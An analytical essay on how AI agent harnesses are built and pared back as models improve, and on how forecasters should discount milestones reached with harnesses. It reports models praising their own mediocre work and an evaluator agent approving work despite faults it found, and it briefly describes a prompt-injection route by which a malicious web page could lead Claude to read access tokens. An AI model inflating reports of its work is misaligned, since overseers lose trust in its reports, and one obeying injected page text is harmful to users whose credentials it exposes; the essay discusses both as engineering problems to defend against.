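
The tasks in these comparisons have tests or medals that show whether an agent succeeded. Much of the work people give to agents has neither, and the evidence about that work comes mainly from the developers who build and rebuild the agents.

### An application builder and three models

The most detailed account is by Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, whose agent builds a complete web application from a request of one to four sentences. An earlier Anthropic harness for such work ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up too early as it approached its context limit. The developers called this context anxiety. Compaction alone didn't fix it, so the harness cleared the context window and started a fresh agent, which read a handoff file on the state of the work and the next steps. These resets used extra time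 and tokens, and the new agent started with only the information in the file.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with compaction. But he also added parts to the harness. A planner expanded the user's request into a full specification, and a generator wrote the application in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicked through the running program in a browser, as a user would, and failed any sprint that fell below a set standard. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished.

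Rajasekaran added the evaluator because models tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find a real fault, then justify approving the work anyway. Making it strict took several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its prompt, which was still far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

The result was slow and expensive. After a drastic cut to the harness failed, Rajasekaran removed components one at a time, beginning with the sprints. Opus 4.6, released during this work, built coherently for more than two hours without them. But without the planner, the generator started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features, so Rajasekaran kept the planner.

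| Component | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Yes | No | No |
| One feature at a time | Yes | Yes, in sprints | No |
| Planner that writes the specification | No, the user wrote it | Yes | Yes |
| Separate evaluator | No, the coding agent tested its own work | After every sprint | After the build |

The resets are the clearest case of absorption here. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company ran the same harness on Opus 4.5 and found that the resets had become "dead weight". But the change from Sonnet to Opus was a move to a more expensive line of models as well as to a newer model. The date is also uncertain, because Prabaker and Wilson (2026), who both work at Anthropic, placed the end of context anxiety one model later, at Opus 4.6, in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*.

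Compaction still had to handle the length of the session, and it seems to have worked better with each model. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 percent however large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent with the same setup. Some of that improvement must come from better searching rather than better summaries.

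### What the application builder cost

Using Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran asked both a single agent and the full harness to build a program in which users design and play simple video games. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in the game did not respond to the keys. The harness's program was playable, although Rajasekaran got stuck behind a wall too high to jump over.

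The harness spent about 22 times as much as the single agent, and its planner had turned one sentence into a specification with 16 features. The comparison therefore does not separate the effects of organisation and money. It would have been fairer to give the single agent $200 as well and instruct it to keep testing and improving its program.

The simplified harness with Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for $124. Because this was a different program from the earlier one, comparing the two costs doesn't show how much Rajasekaran saved by dropping the sprints. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as a recording button that didn't record. Rajasekaran concluded that the evaluator was worth its cost for work at the edge of the model's ability, but not for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone.

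### Instructions deleted from Claude Code

Anthropic has also reduced the harness of Claude Code, its main coding product. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

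One of the old rules was to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The rule was wrong for some users and some complicated code, but Anthropic accepted that because earlier models wrote so many incorrect comments. In the new prompt, Anthropic instructs the model to match the surrounding code. This looks like absorption, since the model now judges how much to comment instead of following a fixed rule.

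Developers moved other instructions rather than deleting them. Advice on reviewing and verifying code went into skills, which are files the model opens when a task requires them, and some advice on tools went into the tools' descriptions. The 80 percent figure includes these instructions, so it overstates what the models absorbed. Shihipar doesn't say how much of the 80 percent they account for.

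The coding evaluations may also not have measured the benefit of some rules. Anthropic wrote strong guidance into the early prompts partly to prevent disasters such as deleted files. If a rule prevented one disaster in 10,000 sessions, an evaluation with 500 tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of including such a case.

### Manus and Open Deep Research

Manus is a general-purpose agent that works on its own virtual computer. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (July 2025), co-founder Yichao Ji defended the agent's to-do list, which it kept rewriting as it worked. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, and Ji explained that rewriting the list repeated the plan at the end of the context, where the model was less likely to overlook it.

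By October, Manus had removed the planning list from its agent. In the spring, perhaps a third of the agent's actions were updates to it, Ji said in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*. Manus replaced the list with a separate planner agent, so its removal doesn't show that models had learned to plan without help.

Ji's team rebuilt Manus five times between March and October, and Ji said the biggest improvements came from removing things and trusting the model more. To prepare for future models, the team keeps the harness fixed and switches between a weaker and a stronger model. If performance rises a lot, the harness probably won't hold back next year's models. The test is sensible and easy to run, but when performance doesn't rise, it doesn't show which component is limiting the model.

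Lance Martin at LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, built Open Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. According to Martin (2025), the first version in late 2024 split every request into report sections, which separate workers researched and wrote in parallel. It avoided letting the model call tools because models did so unreliably. Within months, models had become better at calling tools, but the fixed procedure kept the agent from benefiting from this improvement.

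Martin then let agents plan the research themselves but still had each one write its own section, so the reports remained disjointed. The reports improved only when Martin moved all the writing to a single final step. This matches Sutton's premise that built-in structure helps at first and later gets in the way. It also shows that developers can miss some old structure even when they are trying to remove it.

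LangChain also gained from adding to a harness. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, reports that the company's coding agent rose from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, when the company changed only the harness. According to Plushcap's summary of the post, the agent's score rose from 52.8 to 66.5 percent. The changes included improvements to how the agent checked its own work.

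### How far to trust the builders

None of these accounts of removal includes a control group, and Rajasekaran also rewrote some prompts while removing components. Users of Ji's product rate each finished session from one to five stars, which is a better measure than one engineer's judgment, but Ji gave no ratings from before and after a change. Developers also have more reason to write about a simplification that worked than about one they reversed.

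The accounts are also less independent than they look, because Martin interviewed Ji for the webinar, later joined Anthropic, and wrote or co-wrote both Anthropic posts that support Rajasekaran's dating of context anxiety.

All three companies have a commercial interest in these claims. Anthropic benefits if customers believe that its newest model needs less engineering, though it also sells tokens, and an elaborate harness uses far more of them. LangChain benefits if customers believe that harnesses will always need work. The most credible statements are therefore the commercially inconvenient ones, such as Rajasekaran's report that Opus 4.6 still planned too little on its own, or Martin's that a LangChain design had held models back.

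### Four purposes of a component

What the developers removed has something in common, which is easier to see when components are grouped by purpose.

| Purpose | Examples | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Making up for a model's weakness | Context resets, sprints, the rule about comments | Removes the need |
| Giving access to tools and data | A shell, a browser, connections to other services | Allows fewer and more general tools |
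| Stating what the user wants | Project notes, preferences, grading criteria | Allows shorter statements |
| Enforcing permissions | Confirmation of sensitive actions, protected passwords | Reduces some interruptions, but can make the limits more important |

Only components that make up for a model's weakness are likely to disappear, because only their usefulness depends on the model being bad at something. Other components meet needs that come from outside the model and that training doesn't change, such as getting a customer's records from another computer, learning which design a user prefers, and letting a company refuse an action.

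An example in Komesarook's *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold* (2026) shows why agents will keep needing access components. An agent that tests two versions of a web page can't work out which one customers will prefer, however well it reasons, because the information doesn't exist until customers have seen them. Something has to publish the pages, wait, and collect the results. Agents can still use fewer access components. Manus needs only 10 or 20 basic functions because the model can reach everything else through a shell. Schmid's *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* reports that the software company Vercel removed 80 percent of its agent's tools and got faster responses.

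In *The Answer to the Harness Question*, Miessler (2026) argues that instructions about how to do a job lose value as models improve, while information about what the user wants gains value because a better model can do more with it. Rajasekaran's planner contains some of each. It passes on a human preference for ambitious applications, and it also compensates for the generator's tendency to start work without a specification. A later model might not have that tendency, and one sentence in the prompt could then state the preference. The planner is therefore a likely candidate for removal, even though Rajasekaran kept it with Opus 4.6.

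Of the human-built parts, permissions have the strongest case for lasting. An agent that decides for itself what it may do has no permissions in any useful sense, however good its decisions are. Better models can also make weak protections less safe. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the access tokens for other services, so an attacker with a malicious web page only had to persuade Claude to read them. Anthropic could have limited what each token allowed, but that would have meant assuming Claude couldn't do much harm with a limited token, so it moved the tokens to where Claude's code couldn't reach them.

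Some permission checks do make up for a weakness in the model. Manus asks users to confirm sensitive actions partly because hostile text on a web page can mislead the model, and Ji expects Manus to ask less often as models get better at resisting such text. Claude Code has a mode in which a second copy of Claude judges whether a command is safe. People may approve fewer actions as a result, but they still set the limits on what the agent can do. According to Willison, Anthropic's staff also review critical changes to Claude Code by hand.

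Cost doesn't fit neatly into the four groups. Komesarook imagines a financial statement with thousands of pages, in which a figure on page 5 must match one on page 800. A model with an unlimited context window could read everything, but an agent that searches for the relevant figures might cost much less. A search component like this lasts until reading the whole document becomes cheap enough, which depends on prices as well as the model's ability.

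### Whether harness work shrinks or moves

Developers agree on much of this but disagree about how harnesses will change. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that "models keep absorbing the harness into their weights". In this view, companies train a model inside a harness, the model learns to do what the harness did, and engineers delete those parts and work on what the model can't do yet. McAteer expects models to absorb memory and the coordination of several agents next, and permissions, identity and trust to stay in the harness.

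One of McAteer's examples is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained to work across several context windows by using compaction. This is better described as learning to use a component than learning to do without it. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with the Provider Adapter, which suggests that a strong model can still rely heavily on such memory services.

Harrison Chase, the head of LangChain, denies that models are absorbing the scaffolding. He accepts that much of what agents needed in 2023 is now unnecessary, but says that other kinds of scaffolding have replaced it. As evidence, he cites the leaked source code of Claude Code, which ran to 512,000 lines. That figure doesn't contradict McAteer's claim that particular components disappear, because the total amount of code is mostly a separate question.

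Both fit Rajasekaran's view that the range of useful harness designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but "moves". McAteer explains the failure of early agents with a calculation that shows why the range could move. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step job only 36 percent of the time. AutoGPT, a popular agent in 2023, ran into this problem. Chase told VentureBeat that it had the same architecture as today's best agents, but that models weren't yet reliable enough to run in a loop.

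Suppose a later model makes a tenth as many mistakes, so that it gets 99.5 percent of steps right. It completes the 20-step job 90 percent of the time, and a developer can reasonably delete most of the checks. But on a 200-step job its success rate is back to 37 percent, and the same kinds of checks are worth adding again. As models improve, any given job needs less of a harness, and developers move on to building harnesses for longer jobs. The given job is the relevant one for a forecaster who wants to know when models will repeat a particular result without a harness.

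In *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, Gu (2026) claims more broadly that future progress in agents will depend "as much on system design as on stronger foundation models". Gu treats performance on long tasks as a function of six factors: the model's reasoning, memory, the choice of context, the choice of skills, the control loop, and the checks on actions. Better models mainly improve the reasoning, and developers have to improve the other five. But Gu describes this as a way of organising ideas, not a formula, so "as much" is a judgment rather than a measured result.

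Gu's evidence includes an Anthropic research system from 2025, in which a team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test. In a related analysis, the number of tokens used accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance by itself, so much of the team's advantage may have come from extra computation. Letting Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its BrowseComp results by only 2.8 percent over the best single-agent runs. The tests differ, so the comparison only weakly suggests that the advantage of teams has shrunk.

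Gu also answers the objection that stronger models will solve these problems themselves. The answer is convincing on permissions and records of what an agent did, but less so on memory. Gu's example is a stored note that gives the location of a piece of code and becomes wrong when somebody reorganises the project. A careful model would check the location before relying on the note, and Gu concedes that stronger models would make such failures rarer. The store has to stay, but much of the machinery for deciding which notes to trust compensates for a weakness in current models.

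### Gary Marcus and symbolic components

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a different conclusion from the parts developers kept. He has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, the previously dominant approach, in which programs follow explicit rules. His reason, set out in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, is that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems generalise well but learn poorly.

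In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus presents Claude Code as "massive vindication". The leaked code included a 3,167-line file, largely if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus says that Anthropic wrote these rules because a language model alone was too erratic, and that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic parts, not scaling. In a post on X, he also cites code interpreters and tool use as support.

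Marcus is right that today's strongest agents combine neural networks with ordinary programs, and the argument about access implies that they will continue to. How far this supports his prediction depends on the definition of neurosymbolic AI, which Scientific American calls "blurry". If the term covers any network that can run a program, the prediction was correct but does little to distinguish one design from another, since few people who expect models to absorb planners expect them to stop using computers.

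The claim about what made Claude Code better is much weaker. AutoGPT also put a language model inside a symbolic loop, and it failed until models improved. The number of branches doesn't show how many make decisions that a model would otherwise make. Mini-SWE-agent also gets competitive results on bug repair with far less code. Olympiad mathematics only partly supports Marcus, because later models no longer needed a proof checker during the exam, though mathematicians now use one to check far more research.

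Models also increasingly write the symbolic part themselves. On BrowseComp, Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score from 45.3 to 61.6 percent by letting it write code to filter its own search results. The gain supports Marcus's view that explicit programs are useful, but it doesn't support writing the rules by hand, because Opus 4.6 wrote the filters for each search and the developers supplied only a place to run them.

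## How much to discount a milestone reached with a harness

Developers can wait for the next model and test whether it still needs a component of the harness, but forecasters have to decide how much a milestone counts when it appears. How much it should count depends on what they are forecasting.

### Systems, models and breadth of use

Suppose a company announces that its AI system audits small firms' accounts as accurately as a trained auditor, using a harness that three engineers wrote for the purpose.

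A milestone reached with a harness needs no discount in a forecast of what AI systems can do, because the system, harness included, did the work. The forecaster only has to check which programs and people were part of the system. AlphaProof's silver-level score in 2024, for example, came from two programs and the people who translated the problems for them.

The result is only a clue for forecasting what a model can do alone. It deserves more weight if a later model is likely to audit accounts without the harness, and still more if that is likely to happen soon.

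A forecast of how widely AI can do such work depends mainly on what harnesses cost to build and run. If AI could take over 200 kinds of office work, and each needed a harness that took five engineer-weeks to write, the harnesses would take about 20 engineer-years, which one company could manage within a year. For 20,000 kinds of work, they would take about 2,000 engineer-years, and building them would delay AI's spread. A general harness doesn't have to be rewritten for each kind of work, so it deserves little discount in this forecast even if no model ever absorbs it.

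Models can also write harnesses. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built harnesses for a weaker model on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. The best one raised the weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached with a harness based on human ideas. If this also works for jobs like auditing, the engineer-years estimated above are far too high. Running costs would remain, and Vats and Golev found that they can differ enormously between harnesses with similar success rates.

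### The lags so far

Most of the dated cases come from games, olympiad mathematics and ARC puzzles. Another is the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and academic partners that does machine-learning research and writes papers about it. Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* dates the system's first version to August 2024 and its second to April 2025.

| Result with a human-built part | Later result without that part | Lag |
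|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov with a hand-made evaluation, 1997 | AlphaZero beats Stockfish with a learned evaluation, 2017 | About 20 years |
| AlphaGo beats a professional after learning from human games, 2015 | AlphaGo Zero, with no human games, 2017 | 2 years |
| AlphaZero plans with programmed rules, 2017 | MuZero plans with a learned model, 2019 | About 2 years |
| AlphaZero plays chess with search, 2017 | Leela's network without search, still 52 Elo points short in 2024 | Over 6 years, unmatched in that test |
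| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 score 28 at the IMO with human translators, 2024 | Gemini and an OpenAI model score 35 from the official text, 2025 | 1 year |
| Public models solve 5 of 6 IMO problems with a checking loop, 2025 | Claude Opus 5 solves all 6 new problems alone, 2026 | About 1 year |
| RedNote's model gets a perfect IMO score in a harness, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Days |
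| Greenblatt, 43.0% on ARC-AGI-1, June 2024 | o3 preview, 75.7%, December 2024 | 6 months |
| Berman, 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | o3 preview, 75.7%, December 2024 | 2 days |
| Berman, 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31%, by December 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Poetiq, 54% on ARC-AGI-2, by December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.8, 62.2%, by June 2026 | At most about 6 months |
| Community harness, 50.2% on ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% on different games, September 2026 | About 6 months |
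| AI Scientist writes papers from code templates, August 2024 | AI Scientist-v2 drops the templates, April 2025 | 8 months, but equal quality not shown |

The eleven completed lags have a median of about six months. Treating the two unresolved cases as longer than the rest raises the median to about a year. But OpenAI's unreleased model matched the checking loop in the same summer, and counting that as the native result would bring the median back to six months.

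The field makes a bigger difference to the lag, which is typically two years in games, one year in olympiad mathematics and six months on ARC puzzles. Five of the eleven completed cases are ARC scores, so a forecast that pools all the cases relies heavily on ARC.

### The AI Scientist and its templates

The first AI Scientist needed people to write a code template for each topic. The template was a small working experiment, such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare, which the system then modified. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version in which a model writes the starting code itself.

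They also added an experiment manager and a tree search to the harness. The manager takes the work through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations. Within each stage, the search runs several versions of the code at once, tries to repair those that crash, and refines the most promising ones. People had to write a template for every topic, but they wrote the manager and the search only once.

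Some human-written guidance remained. In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, the blogger lovkush noticed that the new prompt still asks for ideas that can start "from the provided codebase", although the example code looked generic. The prompts printed in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explain how to move a model onto a GPU and how to name the saved data, and they list ten example datasets.

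The team submitted three of the new system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. But the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, and people had picked the most promising outputs at every stage. The team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. It had not submitted the first version's papers anywhere, so we can't tell from the acceptance whether the results improved.

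The few available comparisons suggest that they did not. Sakana warns in a note on the code, quoted by lovkush, that the second version "doesn't necessarily produce better papers than v1" and has lower success rates. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, had an AI reviewer rate published examples from several systems on a scale from 1 to 10. The first AI Scientist averaged 3.30 and the second 2.75. Their own system, which starts from a published paper and its code, averaged 5.75.

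These scores are weak evidence, because developers choose which papers to publish, and Miyai and colleagues also picked the best of their system's papers. Their system also used a newer coding agent, so its lead may not come from its human-written starting code. Still, nobody has shown that removing the templates didn't make the results worse, which would have to be true if later models had absorbed them.

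Better models may be able to do what the harness did. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with more recent models. Each average covers only three or six papers, and the trend combines results from both versions of the system.

Dropping the templates counts as real progress in a forecast of how widely AI can do research, because the team could aim the system at the workshop by giving it the theme. The change should have little or no effect on a forecast of how good the research will be.

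### Successions that nobody recorded

AlphaGo Zero is famous because it learned without the human games that AlphaGo had needed. Few celebrated papers describe a planner that is still in place three versions later, or a project that its developers abandoned because neither the model nor the harness was good enough. A list of remembered cases therefore overstates how often absorption happens.

Selective reporting can make absorption look much more common than it is. Suppose later models absorb 30 of 100 harness components within two years, and developers write about 20 of those 30 but only 5 of the other 70. The published accounts would then show absorption in 20 of 25 cases, or 80 percent, when the true rate was 30 percent.

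Selection also biases the lags toward shorter ones. A result from March 2026 could have a lag of at most nine months by December, so recent cases either have short lags or are missing from the table. This partly explains why the lags were longer in games than on ARC puzzles, though faster progress may also have contributed.

Late testing can also make the lag between success with a harness and success without one look longer than it was. Once a harness works, its developers have little reason to pay for a run without it, so a model may be able to do the task alone months before anybody checks. The Poetiq lag is an upper limit for a similar reason.

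A forecaster could reduce these biases by choosing the cases in advance. For example, they could list every harness that leads a public leaderboard on 1 January, then test the best new model without each harness every three months, including on benchmarks that people no longer discuss. Controlled comparisons come closer to this approach than histories do, because researchers choose the harnesses before they see the results. Their results are also more mixed. In Starace's experiment, for instance, the gap between harnesses did not shrink for the strongest Anthropic model on harder questions.

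### A calculation with two inputs

The discount for a model alone depends on the chance *a* that later models can absorb the component at all, and on the median lag *m* if they can. Suppose that in each period of length *m*, models alone reach half of the remaining milestones whose components can be absorbed. Then the chance that a model alone reaches a given milestone by time *t* is *a* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)).

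Suppose *a* is 70 percent and *m* is 12 months. Both values are invented, though 12 months is roughly consistent with the table of lags. Out of 1,000 such milestones, 700 depend on an absorbable component. After one year, 350 of the 1,000 (35 percent) have a native counterpart, and after two years, 525 (52.5 percent) do.

The other 475 are 175 absorbable cases that are taking longer than usual and 300 that will never be absorbed. So if two years pass without a native result, the chance that the component is absorbable falls from 70 percent to about 37 percent. The chance of a native result in the third year is half that, about 18 percent.

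| Chance absorbable | Median lag | Native result within 1 year | Native result within 2 years | Chance absorbable if none after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 months | 35% | 52.5% | 37% |
| 40% | 12 months | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| 90% | 12 months | 45% | 67.5% | 69% |
| 70% | 6 months | 52.5% | 66% | 13% |
| 70% | 24 months | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| 70% | 20 years | 2% | 5% | 69% |

A forecaster can read the discount off the table. If a native result today counts in full, a scaffolded result counts in proportion to the chance that a native one follows by the forecast date. On the original numbers, the discount is 65 percent for a forecast one year ahead and 47.5 percent for two years. It never falls below 30 percent, because 30 percent of the components never go away.

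If the lag is twenty years, the milestone is little help in predicting the next two years, and two years without a native result are almost no evidence about whether later models can absorb the component. The forecaster's probability that they can falls only from 70 percent to 69 percent.

Nobody knows beforehand whether a case will turn out like ARC or like chess. Suppose the 70 percent is made up of 60 percent with a median lag of one year and 10 percent with a median lag of twenty years. After five years without a native result, the chance that the component is absorbable is about 26 percent, compared with 7 percent if every absorbable case had a one-year median. Yet the chance of a native result in the sixth year is about 3 percent either way. Someone applying this to chess in 2002 would have been right to expect no learned champion in 2003 while still allowing for one later.

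### What should move the estimate

**Automatic checking** should raise the chance of absorption and shorten the lag. If a program can check answers, developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and train it on the attempts that worked. Games, ARC puzzles and Lean proofs have such a check, and they account for most of the short lags. A check isn't enough by itself, since chess always had one and the learned evaluation still took twenty years. Research papers have no reliable check, which is one reason to expect the AI Scientist's harness to last longer.

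**Bespoke or general design** affects breadth more than absorption. If the harness is bespoke, a model-alone forecast depends mainly on whether developers will train on tasks like the one it serves. They had strong reason to train on bug repair, but have much less reason to train on the accounts of small firms. A general harness with a shell may never disappear, but a forecaster can count the shell as part of the minimum and consider only whether later models will absorb the rest.

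Later models have almost no chance of absorbing a component whose purpose is to provide access to data, state what the user wants or enforce permissions, so it makes no sense to wait for a model to reach the milestone without it.

**Shrinking gains** from one model to the next are the most direct evidence that later models are absorbing what a harness does, provided that the newer model still fails enough tasks for the harness to make a measurable difference. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found that harnesses helped less as the model inside them got stronger, and sometimes disturbed answers that were already right. Steady or growing gains should only slightly lower the estimated chance of absorption, since a harness's benefit can rise before it falls.

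These considerations can produce very different discounts, as three more invented cases show.

| Milestone | Chance absorbable | Median lag | Native within 1 year | Native within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, with a harness that samples and checks many answers | 90% | 6 months | 68% | 84% |
| Reviews of research in a medical specialty, with a specialist's rules in the harness | 60% | 24 months | 18% | 30% |
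| Hotel bookings, with a connection to the hotel's database | Near 0 | – | Near 0 | Near 0 |

In the last row, "without a connection to the database" was the wrong minimum to choose, so the row does not mean that AI will be bad at booking hotels.

### Counting the same progress twice

After a system completes a task with a harness, a later model often completes it without one. A forecaster who updates fully on both results counts the same progress twice.

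Suppose a native result would lead a forecaster to expect some larger achievement 12 months earlier. If the result comes with a harness, and the chance of a native one within two years is 52.5 percent, the forecaster should move the date up by about 6.3 months. When the native result arrives, the forecaster should move the date up by only the remaining 5.7 months. Someone who moves it up by 12 months each time ends up with a date that is a year too early.

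The same adjustment applies when no native result appears. After two years without one, the chance of one in the following two years is about 28 percent, so the original 6.3 months should shrink to 3.3. People seldom make this correction, because news outlets don't report that a model still hasn't done something.

The mistake is easy to make with Olympiad mathematics, because a better score made news each year from 2024 to 2026. But a forecaster who had expected a native gold within a year of AlphaProof should have changed their forecast only slightly when it came. The later result may also have depended on the earlier one, if Google DeepMind trained Gemini on AlphaProof's proofs.

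A forecast that extends a trend line can also count harness improvements twice if it adds a separate allowance for them. A chart of the best benchmark score at each date usually includes results achieved with harnesses, so extending its trend line already assumes that harnesses will keep improving at their past rate.

### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for comparing improvements made after a model's main training. The unit, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement from a bigger training run. If a harness makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the compute, the harness has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

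Davidson and colleagues calculated each technique's gain from other researchers' published results for tools, prompts, harnesses, methods of choosing among answers, and extra training data. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. An agent harness called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark, but made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual figures, many of which are lower bounds. They also pointed out that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is worth less than five times the training compute, because extra training compute improves a model at nearly everything.

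Measuring gains in effective compute gives a second way to estimate the lag. Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms were adding the same again, for a combined tenfold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, models would make up a fivefold gain in about 8 months, a tenfold gain in a year and a twentyfold gain in about 16 months. If only compute grew, each would take twice as long.

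These waits are close to the recent lags in mathematics and on ARC puzzles, which is mildly reassuring because the two estimates come from different evidence. But the conversion assumes that more training can replace the component. Davidson and colleagues credit a model that uses a web browser with a gain of more than 13 on answering questions. A bigger training run could teach a model more facts, but not about events after its training ends.

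The figures are also old. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that agent harnesses have become much more complex since the LATS estimate. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict such gains, but warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

### Unhobbling as a separate source of progress

Aschenbrenner named a third source of progress besides compute and algorithms, "unhobbling". Models have abilities that they can't use well as plain chatbots, and techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, tools and harnesses let them use those abilities. On this view, a result achieved with a harness deserves almost no discount, because the model already had the ability.

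The account fits cases like GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 with better memory settings. It fits less well when the harness contains knowledge the model lacks, such as the chemistry rules in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

Unhobbling is also easy to count twice. Step-by-step reasoning counts as unhobbling when users prompt for it, but looks like an improvement in algorithms once a developer trains it into a model, as OpenAI did with o1. A forecaster who adds up the three sources has to count such a technique under only one of them.

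### Two forecasts for one benchmark

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) made separate forecasts for simple and elaborate harnesses. It predicted that by January 2026 the best models would score 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 87 percent with an elaborate one.

The forecast for simple harnesses was much too low. Claude 4 Opus, a model from 2025, scored 67.6 percent with mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-5.2 later reached 72.8 percent with only a command line. The simple harnesses weren't identical, so the comparison is approximate. But models with simple harnesses covered more than half the gap between the two forecasts, and a forecaster who had ignored every result from an elaborate harness would have been surprised by how well they scored.

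That does not make the other forecast the right one for models alone. It was too high for them by about 14 points.

### METR's time horizons under different harnesses

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the 50 percent time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extends the trend in these horizons to estimate when AI will outperform the best human programmers. If harnesses had produced much of the trend, the forecast would partly be extrapolating the work of METR's engineers.

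According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model on a larger separate set. They usually choose either ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, or Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before each step. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others, and that METR treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds.

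Critics suspected that commercial coding products would do much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models. METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

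Judging from the transcripts, this may be because developers built these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its own four-step plan to a poor solution and submitted it rather than starting again.

So for those models and tasks, a horizon measured in a good general harness needs hardly any discount for the choice of harness. But even ReAct provides tools and a loop, so the comparison does not show that harnesses add nothing. METR's tasks are also well specified and scored automatically, and its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the gains from elaborate harnesses appeared on the largest jobs, which METR can't yet measure well.

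METR found something similar with much weaker models in a 2024 study of agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to PulseAugur's summary, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points. METR's own changes to prompts and tools produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant.

METR (2024) had the opposite aim of working out how much safety margin to add when a model seems harmless today but someone might later build a better harness for it. A company deciding whether to release a model should count what it could do with a good harness, even if someone forecasting what models can do alone would count only part of that.

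### The case for no discount

People use whole AI systems. If a model can audit accounts with a harness, the client doesn't care which part did the work. Recent models have taken six months to a year to do without a harness what earlier models did with one. That lag is shorter than the uncertainty in most forecasts of AI progress, so correcting for it may be false precision. And if models can write harnesses for other models, the human labour of building them may soon stop mattering too.

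This argument is right for forecasts of systems, but for the other two kinds of forecast it relies on the favourable cases. The Duke University harness that almost solved one ARC-AGI-3 game made no difference on another, so its high score on the first was a poor guide to how the same system would do on the second. The AI Scientist became more widely usable without its templates, but apparently less reliable. Short lags also come mostly from tasks with automatic checks, which much paid work lacks.

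Ignoring the harness can also give the model credit for something else's work, as with the geometry problem in the 2024 olympiad result.

### The case for a full discount

A forecaster could follow ARC Prize's rule against specially built harnesses and ignore a milestone until a model reaches it alone. This avoids double counting and guessed probabilities, and it gives no credit for clever engineering. If a model reaches the milestone alone soon after the harnessed system does, waiting delays the forecaster by only a few months.

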